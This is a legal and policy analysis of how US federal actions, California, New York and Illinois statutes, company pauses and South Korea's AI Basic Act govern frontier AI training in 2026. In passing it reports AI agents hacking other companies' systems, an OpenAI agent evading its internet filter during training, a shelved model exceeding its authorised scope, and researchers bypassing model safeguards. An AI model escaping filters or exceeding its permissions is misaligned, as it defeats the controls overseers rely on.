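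Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This prevents an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for such a requirement, but it is not the explicit prohibition that Washington Technology describes. Congress could still create a licensing scheme, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

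### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter under separate export-control rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Public reports traced the letter to a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

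Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. The same day, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

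The letter's legal authority is open to dispute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged that authority plausible three days after the letter, while the facts were still unclear. Commerce cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also objects that the letter targets the models and does not identify any controlled item that a user would receive from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set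 aside.

For these two models, the letter came close to requiring prior approval for deployment, despite the assurance in Executive Order 14409. It did not forbid Anthropic to train anything, but it could have slowed development, because until the second letter Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign researchers could work with the two models. A government might try to obstruct a training run by applying the same approach to a model still in development, but this would regulate who may access the model, and staff who are US citizens could continue with a run of any size.

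### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

In the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to keep the models from breaking into technical systems. Each company also promised an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure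 problems are fixed.

The Accord comes closest to a training limit in requiring a company to monitor a model during training, but it does not specify any result that would require the company to stop. It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document does not call on Congress to act now and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. A company that advertised audits it had not carried out could conceivably face a case for deceiving consumers, but the case would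 concern the false claim, not the training.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to draft a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The definition would affect regulation only if Congress enacted it and attached duties to it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force of senior officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the announcement did not specify the task force's authority or give it a role in enforcing the Accord.

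Its main task is to write a report within 120 days, or by the start of February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement. According to media accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would restore a federal reporting duty, but it would be triggered by incidents rather than planned training runs. The report is also to cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative.

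Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, called in November for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk.

### The companies' own pauses

The companies themselves initiated the training halts of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

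Anthropic had loosened its own policy on pausing earlier in the year. On 31 August, it described a narrower halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but other training could continue.

OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run on September 20 got past the filter restricting its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

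The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had already trained the model when it made this decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic ordered these halts themselves. No federal law required them, and Biden's order would not have required them even if it had still been in force. Pausing is consistent with the promise both companies made by signing the EU's Code of Practice, but the companies decide when to stop and resume.

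Pausing together would expose the companies to a different legal risk, antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed such suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, and that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern.

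## California, New York and Illinois: published safety plans above 10^26 operations

California and New York both nearly prohibited the use of dangerous AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024, and New York removed the prohibition from its law by amendment in March 2026. Under the current laws in these two states and Illinois, a company may train a model of any size. If training takes more than 10^26 operations and the company is large enough, it must publish a plan for managing the worst risks and follow it. These laws could interrupt a training run only through the duty to follow that plan.

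### SB 1047: conditions before training

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, went furthest. It would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded runs just above 10^26 operations. A rented chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run of 10^26 takes about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $208 million at $3 an hour, but less than $100 million once the price falls below $1.44.

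Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, implement a written safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol would have had to set out tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the conditions in which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off a customer's training run.

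A developer that had met the bill's conditions could have started a run of 10^27 or 10^28 operations the same day, without anyone's permission. The bill would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Training and testing were exempt, so a developer could have kept training a model that it was not allowed to release.

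Under SB 1047, a court could still have stopped a training run. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction. If a developer had begun a run without a shutdown capability or a protocol, a judge could have ordered it to stop until it had both. No law the three states have since enacted gives the attorney general a comparable power over training. The bill also set larger fines, up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat.

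In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A new bill, SB 53, was intended to put the group's recommendations into law. In their analysis, California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch".

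### The prohibition that New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set no conditions for starting a training run. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, did bar a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

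The definition of deployment was unusually wide because it included the developer's own use of the model. It made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model" and for evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models". Since only the evaluation exception mentioned other models, using a finished model to help build its successor would probably have counted as deployment. The prohibition would then have covered research inside AI companies, which most rules on release do not cover.

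Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of the original text was replaced with language similar to California's. The original text was to apply from the ninetieth day after signature, 19 March, so New York's prohibition appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027.

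| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; also smaller models that learn from such a model, if their compute costs more than $5 million | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations, whatever they cost |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
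| A model that poses an unreasonable risk | The developer may not deploy it | The developer applies its own published framework |
| The developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment, apart from training, testing and legal compliance | Does not count as deployment; the developer reports its risk assessments |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
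| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |

The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaces the prohibition with a requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The first version allowed the attorney general to ask a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Under the amended version, the developer decides what risk it will accept, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow its own procedure. The opening findings still express the hope that developers will take "due care" in developing and deploying frontier models, but no later section requires it.

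The second text also changed who counts as a large developer. Under it, a start-up that has raised billions and spent $1 billion on training, but has nothing to sell yet, has only the lighter duties instead of the full set it would have had under the first text.

### Which models and developers California's SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

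AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If an update six months later takes another 10^25, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, although no single stage exceeded the threshold.

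Unlike the European count, California's doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer that used an older model to write several trillion tokens of text could argue for leaving that computation out.

California also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This seems to count only the person's own computing, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's very large model would take on no duties. There is some doubt, because the definition of the model includes the original training run in the total without specifying who carried it out.

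The word "intends" means that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a sufficiently large run, before any finished model exists. For most companies, this status brings few duties at first. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report serious incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and risk assessments.

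SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, and New York and Illinois copied this limit. A company with little revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations, ignore its reporting duties and face no fine under the main penalty clause of any of the three laws. The revenue threshold protects small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that a company has trained but not yet sold.

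The threshold exempts individual models as well as companies. If most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Sam McCandlish stated, California's framework and report requirements do not apply to those models, even if a larger model makes Anthropic itself a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold itself.

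### What a large developer has to publish and report

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which SB 53 defines as a set of technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (excluding falls in share prices), in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

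The framework must cover ten subjects. The developer must explain how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer does not have to say when it would stop training. SB 1047 would have required every protocol to include this as part of the conditions for a full shutdown.

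A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment, so they can examine it before the report is ready. A developer that trains a model but never releases it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for that model.

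For models in internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. A company could therefore use a model to write its code and run its experiments for a year while no one outside the company except the state office reads the assessments.

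Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

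On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past its internet filter during training. Because nobody was hurt, the incident was reportable in California only if evading a filter is a deceptive technique and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and both points are arguable. New York's original text would have fitted the event better, since it covered critical failures of technical controls and a model acting other than at a user's request, where these gave evidence of increased risk. New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition instead.

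A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident as required, makes a materially misleading statement about its framework or doesn't follow the framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

### What New York and Illinois add

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. The three statutes share most of their definitions word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states and across the country. A federal law could pre-empt SB 53.

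| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
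| Statement on file before developing a model in the state | Not required | Required; renewed every two years | Required; renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

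New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, except for academic research at accredited colleges and universities. Its new office has more discretion than its Californian counterpart. Reports on internal use are due quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the office can share reports with other parts of government and may consider requiring further reports or publications. From 2028 it will publish an annual report recommending changes to the law. The office can make rules only to implement the statute, which does not limit training, so it could not impose a limit by regulation.

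One provision in New York and Illinois is in substance a reporting duty, though it is phrased as a prohibition. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. Neither law lets officials reject a complete statement because the model is too large or too dangerous, and neither makes the developer wait for approval. A company that trains without a statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid costs.

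The Illinois audit is the more important addition. Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. The Illinois auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, though the developer may require that this happen on its own premises and without copying.

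The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who finds a serious departure can recommend improvements but cannot halt anything. Because the audit measures the company against the statute and its own framework, a developer that fully follows a lax framework would pass.

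Two other California measures of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also concern outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, but neither would have limited training.

### When a company's own promise becomes enforceable

All three laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Under each law, a developer can be penalised for breaking the commitments it makes in that framework.

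Suppose a company's framework commits it to halt the training of any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, until certain safeguards are in place. If tests during a run reveal that ability and the company continues training without the safeguards, the attorney general can sue. The state has to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it, not that the model is dangerous or the risk was unreasonable. That is a much simpler case than SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act would have required.

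The attorney general would first have to learn that a company had broken its safety framework, which is hard because outsiders cannot see a training run and the company runs the tests itself. SB 53 protects employees who work on risk when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including a breach of the framework. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. From 2028, Illinois auditors will be another source of information, because they must describe material departures from the framework, such as a promised pause that the company never made.

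Even a successful case might not stop the training run, because the remedy in all three laws for breaking a framework is a fine. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 1% of the $100 million in compute at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. A company that expects a large commercial gain from the finished model could treat the fine as a business expense. The total could grow if a court counted each day of training as a separate violation. The laws don't specify how to count violations, but New York and Illinois set a daily fine only for a missing disclosure statement, which suggests that their legislatures did not intend one for a broken framework. California's attorney general might also sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, but doesn't make clear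 whether such a suit would succeed.

The larger weakness is that the developer can change its promises. The laws require a framework to address certain subjects but set no minimum for what the developer must promise on each. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a revised framework also leaves it unclear which version binds the company in the meantime. A company might revise its framework, resume a paused training run the next day and publish the revision four weeks later. It would argue that it complied with the framework as revised and met the publication deadline. The attorney general would answer that the company must comply with a published framework, so the old version binds it until the new one appears. The second reading better fits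 the purpose of a transparency law, because under the first the public could be relying for up to a month on a framework the company had already replaced.

As of early December 2026, neither the New York nor the Illinois law has taken effect, so only California can bring a case against a developer for violating its own framework. California will also produce the first official statistics. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, and its attorney general must do the same for disclosures by employees.

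### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, the kind of promise that SB 53 could have made binding. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after the Californian law did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

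If the policy served as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the old pledge was enforceable in California for 54 days, from 1 January to 23 February. During that time, the attorney general could have sought a penalty if the company had continued training without adequate safeguards. After that, the same conduct would have been lawful whenever Anthropic had no significant lead. To make the change, the company only had to publish the new version with a justification by 26 March.

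The rest of the pledge would be harder to enforce. Whether a developer has a significant lead depends on its rivals' unreleased models, and neither the developer nor the attorney general has reliable information about them. A developer that wanted to continue could point to almost any credible rumour of a strong competing model, and the state would have to show that the developer did not believe it.

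The pledge to pause may never have been enforceable, because the law binds a developer only to the document it publishes as its framework. A company can write a narrower framework for the state and keep a more ambitious safety policy as a voluntary statement. If it broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. That ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a company that sincerely intended to pause and later changed its mind would probably not be liable.

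SB 53 may therefore discourage companies from making the specific commitments that would make it effective. Each specific commitment in a framework exposes the company to a penalty, and a vague framework that covers all ten subjects carries very little risk, so a cautious lawyer would advise writing less. Publicity discourages companies from weakening their frameworks, since they have to do so openly and give a reason that employees, customers and journalists can examine. Anthropic's revision attracted that kind of attention, but the company made it anyway. A legislature that wanted firmer commitments could require every framework to state the conditions for halting a training run, as SB 1047 would have done, and delay any weaker version until officials had reviewed it.

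## South Korea: safety duties above 10^26 operations

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the same threshold as the three American states, 10^26 operations. If a system took at least that many operations to train and meets two further conditions, the company behind it must manage its risks and report to the government. These duties may not yet apply to any model. The Act doesn't limit the size of a training run. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that, unlike the EU's AI Act, it also doesn't list any prohibited practices.

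The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, mainly to help the Korean AI industry grow, and much of it deals with research, data, start-ups and skilled workers. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) enforces it. Before the Act took effect, officials described its duties for the most advanced systems as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's took effect three weeks before Korea's.

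### The three conditions

Article 32 of the Act imposes the safety duties but leaves the compute threshold to a Presidential Decree, so the government can change the number without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree took effect on the same day as the Act. As the journalist 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains, a system must meet all three of its conditions:

- its training took a cumulative total of 10^26 operations or more;
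- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The ministry chose the threshold with the American figure of 10^26 in mind. The decree's threshold refers to the total number of operations used in training, but some English accounts get the unit wrong. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, describes it as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the cluster speed at which President Biden's order required owners to report.

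The two added conditions make the Korean rule narrower than the American state laws, which do not apply such tests to the model itself. A weather model trained with 10^26 operations would probably fail the third condition. A language model that passed the threshold in 2025 may fail the second condition in a few years, when its technology is no longer the most advanced.

The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but the South Korean rule also lacks any such power. A system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside Article 32, however dangerous it is. If Sam McCandlish's statement is accurate, so are most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

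Korean officials call systems that meet the three conditions "high-performance AI". The Act has a separate category, "high-impact AI", for systems of any size used in sensitive areas such as medical devices, hiring, lending and nuclear safety. A system that falls into both categories is subject to both sets of duties.

The government amended the decree in July 2026, but the changes described in 머니투데이's *경력단절·지방 중기 재직자도 AI 취약계층…AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern public procurement, research institutes and disadvantaged groups' access to AI. In November, 김 still gave the threshold as 10^26 operations.

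### What a covered company has to do

A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle, and set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the science minister. Unlike the American state laws, Article 32 doesn't require the company to publish a safety plan, so outsiders may learn little about how it complies.

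The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice, which would be binding. The ministry released a first draft with the draft decree in 2025. It was still taking comments on a draft in August 2026, when BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, responded with *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026). There seems to be no public report that the ministry has since adopted the notice. The deadlines below for submitting results come from the 2025 draft, as summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, and those for incidents from the 2026 draft.

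| Duty | When it applies or falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks | Throughout the life cycle | Article 32 |
| Maintain a system for managing risks and incidents | No separate deadline | Article 32 |
| Submit results to the minister | Three months after confirmation that the system is covered, one month after a material change, seven days after a serious incident, and then every year | 2025 draft notice |
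| Report that an incident has happened | 24 hours after learning of it | 2026 draft notice |
| Report the initial response | Seven days after the first report | 2026 draft notice |
| Report the cause, the damage and the plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days after the first report | 2026 draft notice |

The 2026 draft also sets out how to count compute. The total covers all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but a company may leave out computation that did not materially improve the system's performance. For example, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including 1.5 × 10^25 on an experimental branch it abandoned, could report 9.5 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a material contribution, which could also help a company that wants to avoid the duties.

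BSA makes a stronger objection to the draft's treatment of companies that modify someone else's system. A company whose "substantial" modification turns an uncovered system into a covered one would take on every duty in Article 32. If the original developer used 9.8 × 10^25 operations and a customer added 3 × 10^24 by fine-tuning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. The customer would have done only about 3% of the computing but might have to assess risks from all of the training, probably without access to the original data or test results. The original developer would have no duties under the article. The EU avoids this outcome with its one-third rule. The Korean ministry could avoid it too by deciding that such a small addition isn't substantial, but the draft doesn't define "substantial" either. BSA proposes limiting the customer's duties to the risks that its own changes create.

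### Before and during training

Article 32 does not require a company to notify the ministry or get permission before a training run. The duty to manage risks covers the whole life cycle, including development, so a developer that expects its system to qualify would be wise to start assessing risks during training. It is much less clear that the ministry could require this during a first run.

The threshold applies to compute already used in training, so a run planned at 10^27 operations does not exceed it on the first day. California's law also covers a developer that "intends" to use enough compute to meet its threshold. According to BSA, the second Korean condition concerns AI that a company has built and operates with the most advanced technology, which fits a working system better than a half-trained one. In DLA Piper's translation, the Act also defines AI developers as those involved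 in the development "and provision" of AI. A company that trained a very large model and used it only for its own research could argue that it provides no AI and so has no duties.

Even if the duties apply during training, the report to the minister could come too late to influence the run. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, performing 4 × 10^19 operations a second, would pass 10^26 operations on day 29 and complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 on day 35. The 2025 draft would give the developer three months to submit its results after confirmation that the system met all three conditions. A run of 10^27 on the same cluster would take more than nine months, so the ministry could receive results during training, but only if someone had confirmed early on that the unfinished system met those conditions.

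### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the minister can investigate after learning of a possible violation of Article 32 or receiving a complaint about one. If the investigation finds a violation, the minister can order the company to suspend or correct the unlawful action.

A company that breaches Article 32 is fined only if it then ignores the minister's order, and the fine is at most 30 million won, about $20,300. That is roughly a fiftieth of the maximum for a first violation in California, and about a ten-thousandth of the $208 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at $3 per chip-hour. For a company that can afford such a run, the fine matters much less than the publicity or the risk of losing Korean customers.

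The Korea Herald reported that the government has also promised a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry would not investigate or sanction companies and would advise them through a support desk. The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and officials said they might extend it. The duties have applied since January 2026. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them.

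Whether the minister could order a company to stop training depends on what counts as the violation. A company that breaks Article 32 has usually failed to do something, such as assess a risk or submit its results, and the obvious remedy is an order to do it. But the ministry could argue that the duty to reduce risks covers the whole life cycle, so a company that keeps training while doing nothing about a grave risk violates the Act by training. Suspending the violation would then mean halting the run. The European Commission could make a similar argument from the clause on mitigation measures in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act.

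Still, the argument looks weak. The Act does not make adequate safeguards a condition of training, as California's SB 1047 would have done. It would also be odd for the legislature to create a power to halt research through a general clause on correcting violations. An order to suspend a service is easier to defend, because by that point the company is offering people in Korea a system whose risks it has not managed.

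The argument is even weaker for a training run abroad. The Act applies to foreign conduct that affects the Korean market, and a model still in training in Texas has no obvious effect on that market. A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds, which Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act* lists as 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or a daily average of one million Korean users. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but a developer that ignored an order to stop a foreign run would face the same maximum fine of 30 million won.

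### Whether any model meets the conditions

According to The Korea Herald, the government believed in January 2026 that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the conditions. The government does not appear to have named one since.

The January assessment is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put both Grok-3 and Grok 4 above the Korean threshold. The ministry may not accept estimates that the developer hasn't confirmed, or it may have concluded that these models failed one of the other two conditions. If so, those conditions are very demanding, because Grok 4 was among the most advanced models of its generation.

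The assessment is also nearly a year old, and newer models may qualify. The ministry is unlikely to determine whether they do while it refrains from investigations, and developers have little reason to volunteer that their systems could seriously endanger people.

### Objections from industry and civil society

During the November 2025 consultation on the Act's decree, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would make Korean AI less competitive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). One of the main complaints was that the definition of the AI subject to safety-management duties was too narrow. The government later said that no model in the world met the conditions for high-performance AI, which supports that complaint, at least for Article 32.

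The start-ups' objections have more to do with the rest of the Act, since the 10^26 rule won't affect a start-up that cannot spend something like $100 million or more on computing. They are more likely to be worried about the labelling of AI-generated content and the uncertain boundary of high-impact AI. In a survey by the Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system in place to comply with the Act. The group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked why Korea had to be first, which Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, thinks is a fair question.

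*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the compute threshold a blunt instrument and recommends that the government test deployed models instead. Testing would cover dangerous models trained with less compute and exclude harmless ones trained with more. But the first official check would come after release, too late to affect the original training run.

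BSA also objects to the incident-reporting rules. The 2026 draft defines an incident partly by harm to "fundamental rights", which in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and the choice of an occupation. BSA fears that companies would have to report minor errors, and that some would assess fewer risks to have less to report. It also considers the 24-hour deadline too short compared with California's usual 15 days. BSA's members would have to file these reports, but its point about the definition is sound, because a company can't meet the deadline without knowing which events count.

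On 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said in Seoul that it was still unclear who has which duties under the Act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, also reports criticism that the Act lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

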